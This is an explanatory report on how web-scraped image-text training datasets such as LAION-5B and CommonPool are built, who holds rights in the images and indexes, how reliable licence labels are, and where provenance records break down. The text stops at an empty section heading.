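# Who owns web-scraped training data, where it came from, and what this means for reproducing and auditing large models

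## How a web-scraped image-text dataset is made

An image-text dataset is a collection of pictures, each paired with text that describes it. Developers use these datasets to train artificial intelligence models that recognise images or generate them from written requests. The largest are made by scraping, in which automated programs gather billions of pictures and captions from public web pages. Most of the pictures belong neither to the people who compile the dataset nor to those who train models on it. The best-known public datasets contain captions and links to the pictures, but not the pictures themselves, and many companies keep their datasets private. So it is often unclear who owns the data behind a model, where a given picture came from, or whether an outsider could rebuild the model or check what went into it.

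### What the models learn from

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. A program feeds in a batch of examples, measures how far off the outputs are, shifts the weights slightly, then repeats with the next batch. The finished model consists of the weights, which a developer can publish without releasing any of the examples.

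OpenAI did this with CLIP in 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes two networks, one for images and one for text, that each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each training step takes N image-text pairs and compares every image with every text, which gives N × N possible pairs. It then adjusts the weights to make the embeddings of the N real pairs more similar and those of the N² − N false pairs less similar. The measure used is cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1 that is higher the more closely two embeddings point in the same direction. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step compared 32,768 real pairs and more than a billion false ones.

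The trained model can score how well any caption fits any picture. Generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion produce pictures from text, but they learn from the same kind of pair, and they need a great many. CLIP's training set has 400 million pairs, compared with about 1.2 million labelled images in ImageNet, long a standard collection in computer vision. Paying people to write that many captions is hardly practical, so developers use captions that already exist.

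### One photograph, from web page to training run

Suppose a photographer licenses a picture of a lighthouse to a travel blog, and the blogger puts it on a page. The page's code includes an IMG tag with the address of the image file. The tag may also include alt text, a short description that appears if the picture fails to load and that screen readers read aloud to blind visitors. The image's address is different from the page's and often points to another company's server, because many sites use cloud providers to deliver images.

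Dataset builders like alt text because it is free and already paired with an image, but its quality as description varies. *Models All The Way Down*, by Buschek and Thorp, reports that fewer than 40% of images on the web have any alt text, and that much of it serves purposes other than describing the image. Merchants on the e-commerce platform Shopify write it with search engines in mind. The presentation-sharing site SlidePlayer seems to fill it in automatically with text from the slides.

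Some weeks later, the blog is visited by a crawler from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008. According to its *About* page, a typical monthly crawl covers more than two billion pages, and the whole archive exceeds ten petabytes. For each page, Common Crawl stores the server's raw response and, in separate WAT files, metadata such as the page's links. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) describes the archive as almost entirely text. The archive therefore records the lighthouse photograph's web address and caption, but not the image itself.

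The next party is the dataset curator, in this case the German nonprofit LAION. According to the article *LAION Roars*, the high-school teacher Christoph Schuhmann and two co-founders started it after the launch of DALL-E in January 2021, and volunteers assembled its largest dataset for roughly $10,000. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. LAION's programs extracted IMG tags with alt text from Common Crawl's WAT files and ran a language detector over the text. About 300 small cloud machines then downloaded the images from the sites hosting them, and the programs dropped captions of fewer than five characters, files under five kilobytes and redundant images.

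LAION used CLIP to compute the similarity between each picture and its caption, and kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and all other pairs that scored at least 0.26. This removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates. Beaumont (2022), in the announcement *LAION-5B*, explains that people chose the two cut-offs by inspecting test results. A slightly different choice would have changed the collection substantially, since Buschek and Thorp counted 937 million pairs, 16% of the dataset, within 0.01 of the cut-off.

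Each image that passes the filters becomes a row in a table. The row holds an identifier, the link to the image file, the caption, the height and width, the similarity score, and estimates of how likely the image is to be sexually explicit and how likely it is to have a watermark. It has no field for the page where the image appeared, the date of the download or the photographer.

LAION then discarded all the images after scoring them, according to its *FAQ*, and anyone who wants them must download them again. *LAION-5B* says in its datasheet that the collection is too large to offer as an archive. By Beaumont's account, LAION had downloaded the images that survived the scoring a second time before the release, to run a larger version of CLIP on them.

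Years later, a company that wants to train a model takes LAION's table and runs Beaumont's *img2dataset* (2021), a free program that downloads the file at each link. By then some links are dead and others deliver a different file. The program's settings also affect the result. By default, it waits ten seconds for a server and doesn't retry, and it skips any picture whose server sends a "noai" marker. It resizes the rest to fit a 256-by-256-pixel square, adds white borders where needed, and saves them as newly compressed JPEGs. The company's copy of the lighthouse picture is therefore smaller than the file LAION scored and has added borders.

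One download of the images from 5.8 billion links took seven days on ten machines and filled 240 terabytes. The links and captions alone take up about 800 gigabytes, roughly 1/300 as much.

### Four meanings of "dataset"

By now the word "dataset" can refer to four different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The process starts with the web archive, Common Crawl's store of pages. Baack regards it as infrastructure rather than a training dataset, since developers filter it before they train on it, and stresses that it is neither the entire web nor a representative sample. A curator then releases an index, which is a file of links, captions and scores. People who talk about downloading LAION-5B may mean only this file. A local copy is the set of pictures that one party got by following an index's links at a given time, so two companies that start from the same index can hold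 different local copies. The last part is the stream of examples that the training program actually fed to the model.

The stream can differ from the local copy in size and in content. OpenAI's program went through its 400 million pairs 32 times, for a total of 12.8 billion examples, and each time it cut a random square out of the resized picture. For this reason, *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) lists "samples seen" separately from dataset size. Its comparison includes models trained on 34 billion samples from the 2.3 billion English pairs of LAION-5B, or about fifteen passes. A builder may also filter the local copy first, so that some of the pictures on its disk never reach the model.

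Whether the photographer's lighthouse picture was "in the dataset" depends on whether that means the web archive, the index, the company's local copy, or the stream of examples the model processed in training. The page may be in the archive even though the image-text pair failed the CLIP cut-off. The pair may be in the index even though the company failed to download the image. If the download succeeded, the model may have processed the image thirty times, cropped differently each time, or never. The photographer can check the archive, and the index if it is public, but only the company would have records of the local copy and the stream, and it may not have kept them.

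### The parties

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, divide the people and organisations along this route into four roles. These include the dataset curator, who compiles and releases the index; the dataset user, who downloads the pictures (the model builder, if the purpose is training); and the data host, who controls the address the link points to.

Their last role, the data owner, is difficult to assign because ownership is so hard to trace on the internet. Lee and colleagues therefore count whoever embedded the picture in a web page as its owner, and assume that this person respected the copyright. That shortcut is workable for a study of billions of items. In the lighthouse example, though, it treats the blogger as the owner, when the blogger only bought permission for one use, and it would do the same if the picture were stolen. The copyright belongs to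 the rights holder, here the photographer. The index records nothing about the photographer unless a name happens to appear in the caption or the link.

An index identifies each picture's host through the domain name in its link. In the English-captioned sample that Lee and colleagues examined, fifty domains supplied about 45% of the pictures. Most web content is served from domains set up purely to deliver files, so the domain name is often little help in working out whose picture it is.

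One organisation can fill several roles. OpenAI was both curator and model builder for CLIP. LAION released an index and then trained models on it with partners including the supercomputing centre in Jülich.

### The main datasets and their users

LAION released LAION-400M in 2021 and the larger LAION-5B in March 2022. LAION-5B had 5.85 billion pairs: 2.32 billion with English captions, 2.26 billion with captions in more than a hundred other languages, and 1.27 billion with captions that the language detector could not assign to a language. Captions in this last group were often names of products or places. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after a Stanford researcher found links to suspected child sexual abuse material in it. Its replacement, Re-LAION-5B, is a subset of the original with 5,526,641,167 pairs (LAION, 2024).

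Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, on the English part of LAION-5B and two smaller subsets of it, one of high-resolution images and one of images that a model rated as attractive. Schuhmann and colleagues note that Google used LAION-400M to train Imagen, and Buschek and Thorp list Midjourney among the generators trained partly on LAION-5B. LAION's researchers also used the data to reproduce CLIP. Trained on 400 million pairs, their version of OpenAI's largest Vision Transformer model classified 72.8% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75.6% for the original. Schuhmann and colleagues had recommended the dataset only for academic research and advised against using models trained on it in products without careful study, but Buschek and Thorp found that developers largely ignored this advice.

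CommonPool followed in 2023. Gadre and colleagues built it for a competition in which every participant trains the same CLIP model with the same code, so that differences in the results come from the choice of data. They therefore wanted a pool without a CLIP cut-off. They extracted about 88 billion link-caption pairs from Common Crawl snapshots of 2014 to 2022, tried to download about 40 billion of them, and obtained 16.8 billion. Filters for sexual and toxic content reduced these to 13.6 billion. The team then removed near-copies of the test images, which left 13.1 billion, and drew the final 12.8 billion at random.

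Unlike the original rows of LAION-5B, each row in CommonPool includes a content hash and the positions of any faces that a detector found. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file that shows whether a later download is the same file. The accompanying download program blurs the detected faces by default. Gadre and colleagues also released random subsets of 1.28 billion, 128 million and 12.8 million pairs for groups with less computing power. DataComp-1B is their best selection from the full pool. A CLIP model they trained on its 1.4 billion pairs reached 79.2% on ImageNet, 3.7 percentage points above OpenAI's, with the same amount of computation.

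CommonPool has authors from thirteen institutions, including LAION, though Buschek and Thorp credit it to LAION alone. It overlaps substantially with LAION-5B because both projects mined the same archive. Lee and colleagues put CommonPool's downloads at more than two million by July 2025.

OpenAI has not disclosed the datasets behind CLIP and DALL-E, its two image-text models of 2021. Radford and colleagues wrote that CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs came from "a variety of publicly available sources on the Internet". They searched for pairs using 500,000 queries, built largely from the words and article titles of English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. *A Comprehensive Survey of Foundation Models in Medicine* (2024) puts DALL-E's dataset at 250 million pairs from online sources.

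| Dataset | Curator and year | Image-text pairs | Source | Open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B | LAION, 2022 | 5.85 billion | Common Crawl | Index, until December 2023 |
| Re-LAION-5B | LAION, 2024 | 5.53 billion | LAION-5B | Index, on application |
| CommonPool | Gadre and colleagues, 2023 | 12.8 billion | Common Crawl | Index with content hashes |
| DataComp-1B | Gadre and colleagues, 2023 | 1.4 billion | CommonPool | Index |
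| CLIP's training set | OpenAI, 2021 | 400 million | Public internet sources | Size and outline of method |
| DALL-E's training set | OpenAI, 2021 | 250 million | Online sources | Size and general origin |

Lee and colleagues use CommonPool to draw conclusions about closed datasets like OpenAI's, reasoning that those also came from the internet. CommonPool seems a fair guide to the kinds of material a closed dataset is likely to contain, but a weaker guide to the proportions, because a collection that caps each of 500,000 queries at 20,000 image-text pairs will have a different mix from a random sample of Common Crawl.

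## What it means to own a training dataset

If LAION's table links to a photograph of a lighthouse, the photographer can forbid people to copy the picture. LAION can set conditions for reusing the table, and a company that downloaded the picture can decide who sees the files on its disks. Each of the three has a different kind of control, and none controls the whole dataset, although people might say that any of them "owns the data".

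### Copyright in each picture

Copyright is the exclusive right to copy and adapt a work. A photographer gets it automatically on taking a picture and keeps it when the picture goes online. Lee, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *AI and Law*, distinguish the public domain, which includes works whose copyright has expired, from material that is merely publicly available. Anyone can read the stories on the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own, for example, but their writers keep the copyright.

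It can be hard to tell who holds the copyright in a picture. In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Schultz searched LAION Face, a 40-million-image subset of LAION's data, for the word "copyright". One caption credits the National Portrait Gallery with Andy Warhol's portrait of Michael Jackson. According to Schultz, the copyright belongs to the Warhol Foundation, and the gallery probably just made the scan. Another caption names Ticketmaster as the owner of the *Frampton Comes Alive!* cover, which belongs to the photographer Richard E. Allen.

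A single picture can also involve several people's rights. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) tests CommonCanvas-XL-C, an image generator trained only on photographs with Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse a work on stated conditions. The generator still drew recognisable versions of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man. The paper includes training photographs that it labels as showing some of these characters. A photographer can license a photo of someone in a Spider-Man costume, but that licence doesn't cover Marvel's rights in the character.

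### Rights in the collection

A curator can have rights in a collection without owning anything in it, as the editor of a poetry anthology can. EU law provides two such rights, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Legal protection*: copyright in the creative selection and arrangement of a database, and a separate right for makers who invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting its contents. Article 7 of the European Union's *Directive 96/9/EC* (1996) lets such a maker stop others from extracting or reusing all or a substantial part of the contents. The United States has no equivalent of this second right, which Sganga (2023), in *Sui generis protection of non-creative databases*, calls a "worldwide novelty" and the directive's most contested provision.

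It is unclear whether LAION has either right. It spent little money, but volunteers did much of the work, and effort counts as investment under the directive. People chose the similarity cut-off but a program applied it, and a court may or may not regard that as creative enough for copyright in the selection. Even if LAION has both rights, they cover only the collection, so the photographer can still sell the lighthouse picture to anyone.

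### The licence on an index

Schuhmann and colleagues released LAION-5B's index under the Creative Commons licence CC BY 4.0, which allows any reuse that gives credit. According to the announcement, the images "are under their copyright". Under its legal text, the licence covers only rights that the licensor has authority to license, so it can cover LAION's rights in the index but not the photographers' rights in the images.

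Ownership of the captions is less clear, because they are in the table but website owners wrote them. *CommonCanvas* (Gokaslan, Cooper et al., 2024) cites the US Copyright Office's view that short phrases often contain too little authorship for copyright. English captions in LAION-5B average 67 characters, so many may be free to copy.

Someone who sees only the label "CC-BY-4.0" next to the dataset's name could easily think the licence covers the images. On Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, the user adamhrv complained in *Suggestion* that the licence belonged to a list of URLs, while both Hugging Face and LAION seemed to use "dataset" for the images, and asked for separate terms. Creative Commons explains that a licence on a database normally extends to any contents that the licensor has rights in, and urges licensors to mark clearly anything they want to leave out.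 LAION did this in one sentence of its announcement, but a short label can't convey the exclusion.

Specialists disagree about which licence applies to LAION's datasets. Gokaslan and colleagues describe them as having an MIT licence, and LAION released the later Re-LAION-5B under Apache 2.0. Both are software licences. The choice of licence doesn't matter to the photographer, because no licence on the index can give away rights in the picture.

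### Holding a copy and having permission

A company that has a local copy of the pictures controls them in practice. It can train on them, delete them or refuse to show them to anyone, whether or not it acquired them lawfully. LAION kept no copies, and says that other people made any image collections now in circulation. In the 2022 announcement, LAION thanks the website the-eye.eu for hosting "a copy of the whole dataset", which could mean the index or the pictures.

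A company can also pay for permission to use data it doesn't own. Its contract with a photo library might allow it to store the pictures and train on them, but not to pass them on, and the permission might end after a few years.

The owner of a work on a platform may not fully control who can train on it. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a licence, in which the owner of a work states how others may use it, from terms of service, which are a contract between a platform and its users. People who upload videos to YouTube keep their ownership but grant Google broad permission to use the videos, possibly including for machine learning. YouTube's terms also forbid outside companies to crawl the site, even for videos that their owners have released under a permissive licence.

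A tourist who appears in someone else's photograph of a lighthouse does not own any part of the photograph. Privacy or data protection law may still entitle the tourist to have the picture removed from a dataset, but that right only limits what others may do with the picture and does not let the tourist sell or license it.

### Four cases compared

The table applies these distinctions to LAION and to three typical companies.

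| | LAION | Company using LAION's index | Company with a private scrape | Company using a licensed library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the pictures | None | None | None, except in its own pictures | None |
| Rights in the collection | Possibly both EU rights | None in the index; possibly some in its own selection | Possibly EU rights; possibly a trade secret | Usually the library's |
| Licence over an index | Grants CC BY 4.0 | Receives CC BY 4.0, for the index only | None, unless it publishes an index | Usually none |
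| Local copy | Discarded | Whatever it managed to download | Yes | Yes, while the contract allows |
| Contract to use the pictures | None | None | Usually none | Yes, within agreed limits |
| Claims of people pictured | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible, unless they signed them away |

Only the company with the licensed library has permission from the rights holders, and it doesn't own the pictures either. A builder can own everything it trains on. Lee, Cooper and colleagues give the example of Disney training a model on screenplays to which it holds all the copyrights.

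### Why builders own so little

Few companies have an archive like Disney's, and buying one as large as a web scrape would be expensive. At one cent per picture, permission to use the 2.32 billion image-text pairs in the English part of LAION-5B would cost about $23 million, not counting the work of finding the owners. Looking at each picture for one second would take a person more than 73 years of continuous viewing. Lee, Cooper and colleagues conclude that the creator of such a dataset cannot know the content, source and context of every item.

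Knowing which website hosts a picture is of limited help in finding its owner. Buschek and Thorp found 140 million of LAION-5B's image-text pairs on Shopify and 72 million on SlidePlayer. A contract with Shopify would not necessarily cover the rights to the pictures, because merchants uploaded them and may have taken them from manufacturers. A company that starts from someone else's index, such as LAION's, has even less information about ownership, because LAION's table has no field for the rights holder.

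Using only openly licensed pictures would avoid most of this, but there are far fewer of them. Gokaslan and colleagues collected about 67 million suitable photographs from Flickr, of which 26 million were licensed for commercial use. The full collection is about 3% of the size of the English part of LAION-5B, and the commercially licensed portion is about 1%.

A dataset can record each picture's licence and still be distributed on terms that conflict with those licences. *Can There be Art Without an Artist?* (2022) quotes a complaint by Micah Elizabeth Scott about MS-COCO, an older image dataset. In one part of MS-COCO, 123,403 pictures had a recorded licence, and 6,614 of them, or about 5%, were unrestricted or covered by US government terms. Scott wrote that the dataset's distribution terms didn't uphold the licence conditions on most of the other pictures.

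Most builders therefore don't ask the owners for permission and rely on legal exceptions that allow some copying without it. LAION cites the European and German exceptions for text and data mining in research, and American companies usually argue that training is fair use. If the exception applies, the builder may copy the pictures, but it gains no rights that it could license to anyone else.

### What a licence label is worth

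A builder that does want permission will probably start with the licence labels on datasets. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study by a volunteer research group of the same name, checked these labels for 1,858 text datasets used in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is a later stage of training that adapts a language model to particular tasks. For each dataset, annotators looked for a licence declared by its creators, then compared it with the labels on three websites.

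The labels were missing for 72% of the datasets on GitHub, 69% on Hugging Face and 70% on Papers with Code. They matched the annotators' findings for only 43%, 35% and 54%, so the initiative reported error rates of over 50%, but most of these mismatches were missing labels. Among datasets that had a label, the initiative's counts imply that the label differed from the annotators' finding 33% of the time on GitHub, 54% on Hugging Face and 14% on Papers with Code. Mahari and colleagues suspect that uploaders often mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

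This audit tested whether labels matched what the authors had declared, but those declarations could also be wrong. Mahari and colleagues observe that most developers seem to assume "that they alone own their datasets", even when other people wrote the text.

In a later audit, Longpre and colleagues traced nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets to their original sources. Only 25% of the text datasets had non-commercial licences, but 99.8% of the text, measured by quantity, carried a non-commercial restriction from at least one source. The figures for video were 32% and 99%. Many of the restrictions on text came from companies like OpenAI, whose terms forbid using a model's output to build competing models. The audit didn't cover image datasets.

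Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, built a program that traces a dataset's sources, and the sources of those sources, and scores each for legal risk on a list of criteria. The dataset receives the worst score found on each criterion. Of 2,852 datasets that looked safe for commercial use by their own licences, only 605 (21%) still did after tracing. This result depends heavily on the scoring, because Kim and colleagues treat scraped web data as high-risk, and one such source is enough to give the whole dataset a poor score. If courts settle that training on web pages is lawful, many of the failures would no longer count.

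Two audits from 2026 suggest that labelling has not improved much. In one of them, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked datasets labelled with MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD licences. These licences allow almost any use but require people who redistribute the material to include the licence text. 96.5% of the datasets lacked the full text, so it is uncertain what permission the label gives.

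*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed 232,270 chains that each lead from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. A few popular datasets account for much of this. ImageNet-1K has no declared licence, but 208 of the 243 models trained on it have one. Wukong, a collection of 100 million Chinese image-text pairs, forbids commercial use, and none of its 89 downstream models passes that restriction on. Whether they must is unsettled, because it depends on whether the law treats a model as an adaptation of its training data. The audit also covers only models with declared training datasets, about 7% of those on Hugging Face.

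### The argument from non-ownership

Because builders own so little, they have a ready explanation for not releasing their data. The Open Source Initiative, in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, gives a moderate version of it. The organisation, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, lets developers of "open source AI" withhold some training data because laws that permit training often limit resharing. A stronger version goes like this:

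1. The builder does not own most of its training data.
2. A builder that does not own data cannot share it.
3. If the builder cannot share the data, nobody else can reproduce the model.
4. If the builder cannot share the data, nobody else can check what went into the model.

So nobody outside the company can reproduce or check the model.

Developers usually don't own the data they scrape, but owning it would not make it public either. Disney could train a model on its own screenplays and keep them all secret, because copyright allows an owner to publish a work but does not require it to.

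A builder can also share data without owning it. Gokaslan and colleagues didn't take the photographs in their collection, but the Creative Commons licences allow them to distribute copies. A builder that scrapes pictures without a licence often has good reason not to distribute copies, but it can still publish links, as LAION did. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires developers to disclose in detail where to obtain public data, which others can inspect for as long as it stays online. Developers may describe data instead of releasing it only when they cannot lawfully share it, as with medical records.

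The claim about reproduction is the strongest part of the argument, because links break and so an index may no longer lead to the same pictures. But having all the files would not guarantee that someone could reproduce the model. The Open Source Initiative notes that even a model's creators find it hard to repeat its training reliably.

An auditor can check a model's training data without keeping a copy of it. For example, they could search the company's files on its premises to find out whether the lighthouse picture was used, or how many pictures came from one website. Schultz examined pictures in LAION Face through a search tool, although neither Schultz nor LAION owned them. The main difficulty with a private inspection is that the auditor needs some assurance that the company is showing them the files it trained on.

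Companies have other reasons for secrecy that apply even to material they created themselves. OpenAI could have published the list of search queries it used for CLIP without distributing any images, but it released only an outline of the method. Such a list may be valuable as a trade secret, meaning information that is worth something because competitors don't have it.

Developers also withhold their sources for fear of lawsuits, since publishing them makes it easier for rights holders to sue. Mahari and colleagues suggest that growing copyright scrutiny discourages developers from naming their sources, as does the work of crediting them all. Jewitt and colleagues describe how Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated labeled as MIT-licensed and was used to train models from several companies. Anthropic later paid $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books.

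Critics of the Open Source Initiative think it concedes too much. *The Missing Third Leg*, a post on the organisation's own forum, objects that people who use a model without its data cannot verify where the data came from and have little freedom to study or modify the model. The Open Source Initiative's *Data is the key to Open Source AI* later summarised the requirement as releasing the full dataset "unless legally impossible". A company that wants to keep its data private has an incentive to read that exception broadly. Copyright may prevent a company from releasing the pictures in a scrape of public web pages, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the links.

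## Knowing where each item came from

A link gives a picture's address but not its full provenance. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), an introduction to the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for provenance records, defines provenance as information about the "entities, activities, and people involved in producing a piece of data", which others can use to judge how far to trust it. For the lighthouse photograph, that includes which page it appeared on, when and on what terms someone copied it, what they have done to the copy since, and whether the file at the original address has changed.

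### Provenance, ownership and authenticity

Knowing where a picture came from doesn't establish who owns it. A company might have a perfect record of downloading a picture from a travel blog and still not know that the photographer owns the copyright. The photographer keeps that copyright even in copies that nobody can trace.

A picture can be fake even when we know where it was downloaded from. Someone could generate an image of a lighthouse that never existed, caption it with the name of a real island and post it on a blog, and the download log could be as complete as one for a real photograph. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) treat authenticity, consent and provenance as separate problems in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*. They argue that many tools handle parts of these problems but that no complete system for provenance exists.

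### What a complete record contains

A complete record for one scraped picture would have at least six fields. LAION-5B's index has one of them.

| Field | What it helps someone find out | In LAION-5B's index |
|---|---|---|
| Page address | Who published the picture, with what credit and under which terms | No |
| Image address | Which server delivered the file | Yes |
| Time of capture | Which version of the page and its terms applied | No |
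| Content hash | Whether a later download is the same file | No |
| Licence or opt-out then in force | What the publisher allowed at the time | No |
| Later edits | How the training example differs from the original | No |

CommonPool includes a hash of each image's content but not the address of the page it came from. Each item also has two capture times, because a curator may download an image long after Common Crawl archived the page. CommonPool's snapshots go back to 2014, so a caption can have been captured years before the image it describes.

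### Where the trail breaks

The address of the page where an image appeared is the first detail that is lost. Common Crawl's files list each image link under the page that contained it, so LAION and the CommonPool team had the page address when they extracted the link, but they left it out of their datasets.

LAION-5B's creators could have kept the page address and collection date of each item. FineWeb-Edu, a large text dataset also made from Common Crawl, has both for every excerpt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, used this information to compare old excerpts with newer robots.txt files, which websites use to tell automated programs whether they may visit and which pages to avoid. More than 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from pages that websites had blocked Common Crawl from visiting by August 2025. Nobody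 could repeat this check on LAION-5B from its index alone.

The image link that remains often leads to a company that stores or delivers pictures for other sites. Lee and colleagues examined the 50 domains that supply the most pictures to the English-captioned part of CommonPool. Content delivery networks hosted 27% of those pictures, and website hosting services another 19%. You can't tell from the terms of amazonaws.com, for example, what a shop or blog permits others to do with the pictures it stores there.

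Reposting hides the author as well. Suppose a reader of the travel blog saves the lighthouse photograph to Pinterest, a site where people collect pictures. Pinterest then delivers a second copy from an address unrelated to the blog, such as i.pinimg.com. A wedding planner embeds that copy in a web page with the alt text "seaside proposal ideas". Common Crawl archives the page, and a curator's program extracts a row containing the pinimg.com link and the planner's alt text.

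An auditor who starts from this row can trace the picture only as far as Pinterest's image server. The row does not identify the planner's page, the reader, the blog or the photographer. Pinterest's terms and robots.txt file are available, but the photographer wrote neither. If the blogger had refused AI crawlers in the blog's robots.txt, the refusal would not apply to the copy at pinimg.com, and deleting the picture from the blog would not remove that copy either. The owner is now the wedding planner under Lee and colleagues' working definition, because the planner embedded the picture. The best remaining clues to the photographer would be inside the picture file, if they survived the copying.

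### Signs of refusal in CommonPool

Lee and colleagues looked for such clues, and for the rules of the sites hosting the files, in two subsets of CommonPool with 12.8 million and 128 million image-text pairs. After they removed captions in other languages and images that no longer downloaded, 4.8 million and 47.7 million pairs remained.

They began with copyright notices. They wrote search patterns (regular expressions) for the © symbol, common copyright phrases and the names of Creative Commons licences, then ran them over the captions and any text that software could recognise in the images. They also checked for a non-empty copyright field in each file's EXIF data, which cameras and editing programs store inside image files. In the larger subset, the patterns matched 98,555 captions (0.21%) and the text in 38,697 images (0.08%), while 1.09 million files (2.28%) had a non-empty copyright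 field. The three groups hardly overlapped, and together they came to 1.22 million image-caption pairs, or 2.55%.

The full pool is 100 times as large, so Lee and colleagues estimate that about 122 million of its English-captioned samples carry some copyright notice or claim. Scaling up the smaller subset gives about 123 million, so sampling error is probably small. But multiplying scales up any mistakes in the method. About 89% of the hits are EXIF fields, which the method counted regardless of their contents. Some others are Creative Commons notices, which grant permission. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out samples captioned in other languages (about half of the pool) and images that no longer download. It also doesn't measure how many pictures are under copyright, because a photograph can be copyrighted without a notice.

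Watermarks are far more common. Lee and colleagues checked 955 random images from CommonPool and found watermarks on 106, or 11% (95% confidence interval 9% to 13%). If that share holds for the whole pool, more than a billion images have one. The search patterns rarely matched text in the images, so few of these watermarks can be formal copyright notices.

Software is poor at finding watermarks in web-scraped images. The researchers tested four detectors on a standard benchmark of about 6,600 images, half of them watermarked, and then on the 955 images from CommonPool. A version of the object detector YOLOv8 caught 96% of the watermarks on the benchmark, and 97% of its alarms were correct. On the CommonPool images, it caught 52%, and only 43% of its alarms were correct. Alarms are less reliable where watermarks are rarer, but this explains only part of the drop, because about 83% of the alarms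 would have been correct if the detector had kept its benchmark error rates. Lee and colleagues found that detectors often mistook other text in a picture for a watermark. The best of the four on web images, a text-reading model called RolmOCR, still missed about 40% of the watermarks, and about half of its alarms were false.

A builder might use the watermark scores in LAION-5B's index to exclude watermarked images. In a hand-checked sample of 1,308 images, Lee and colleagues found that the usual cut-off of 0.5 would miss 49% of the watermarked ones, and that about two-thirds of the images it removed would have no watermark.

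Two people read and classified the terms of service of the 50 largest domains. Sites that forbid scraping supplied 60% of the pictures from these domains, but only 3.2% of the pictures came from sites that also forbid AI use. A third of the pictures came from sites that limit use to personal, research or non-commercial purposes.

The 60% figure applies only to the 50 domains, which supply about 45% of the English-captioned pictures. If no other site forbade scraping, the overall share would be 27%. The true share is presumably higher, but smaller sites seem to have fewer restrictions. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the domains behind three large text datasets and found restrictive terms on 51% of the largest ones and 16% of a random sample.

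Lee and colleagues also requested robots.txt files from 96,436 addresses within the 50 domains and received 81,273, which covered 1.13 million images in the smaller subset. Files covering 48% of those images fully blocked GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data, while files covering less than 2% fully blocked all programs. The standard software for downloading CommonPool's images doesn't identify itself as GPTBot, so a site that blocks only the well-known AI crawlers hasn't blocked someone using that software.

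These files show site owners' preferences in 2025. CommonPool's links come from pages archived no later than 2022, and OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, so no site could have named GPTBot in time to stay out of the index. Files covering 28% of the pictures also blocked CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, although Common Crawl respects robots.txt and all the links came from its archive. Lee and colleagues suspect that sites added the block afterwards. Some may have had it all along, because CCBot follows only the robots.txt file of the site whose page it visits. If the wedding planner's site allows CCBot, the Pinterest link enters the archive even if pinimg.com blocks CCBot. A record with page addresses and dates could help distinguish the two explanations.

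### What documentation can restore

Dataset creators can document their work in a datasheet or a data card. A datasheet is a questionnaire in which they explain why they built a dataset, how they collected and filtered it, and how others should use it. A data card is a shorter public summary, such as the description page for a dataset on Hugging Face. Both describe the dataset as a whole. LAION-5B's datasheet can help someone understand how LAION chose 5.85 billion pairs, but it can't show which page the lighthouse photograph came from.

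*Croissant* (2024) introduces a format for describing datasets in a way that software can read. It has four layers: general facts such as the name, version and licence; the files; the structure of the records in them; and the records' role in training, such as which ones are for testing. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) covers an extension that adds documentation for responsible use.

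*Croissant Baker* (2026) presents a tool that generates these descriptions automatically. The paper suggests using them to detect changed files before training. LAION-5B's files are tables of links, so this check could catch an altered table but not a new picture at an old link. The tool includes responsible-use information only if a user provides it. Even if software creates a field for the page address, it can't fill that field from a table that never had the address.

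Documentation also tends to get lost when developers combine datasets. In their paper on authenticity and consent, Longpre and colleagues find this problem especially serious in collections of hundreds of datasets, which often omit the original records because there is no standard structure.

Researchers can recover some of the missing information from other sources. They could search Common Crawl's archive for an image link and find the page that contained it, although a popular picture may appear on dozens of pages. They can also recover some old opt-outs, because Common Crawl archives robots.txt files with their dates. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that each release contained valid robots.txt files for, on average, 409,000 of the million most visited sites.

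Other facts are probably lost unless someone recorded them at the time. Computing a content hash requires the original file, and only the curator's logs would show the date an image was downloaded. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) describes a tag that a server can send with an image to restrict its use. Common Crawl archives almost no images, so its archive would rarely contain that tag.

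### How opt-outs have spread

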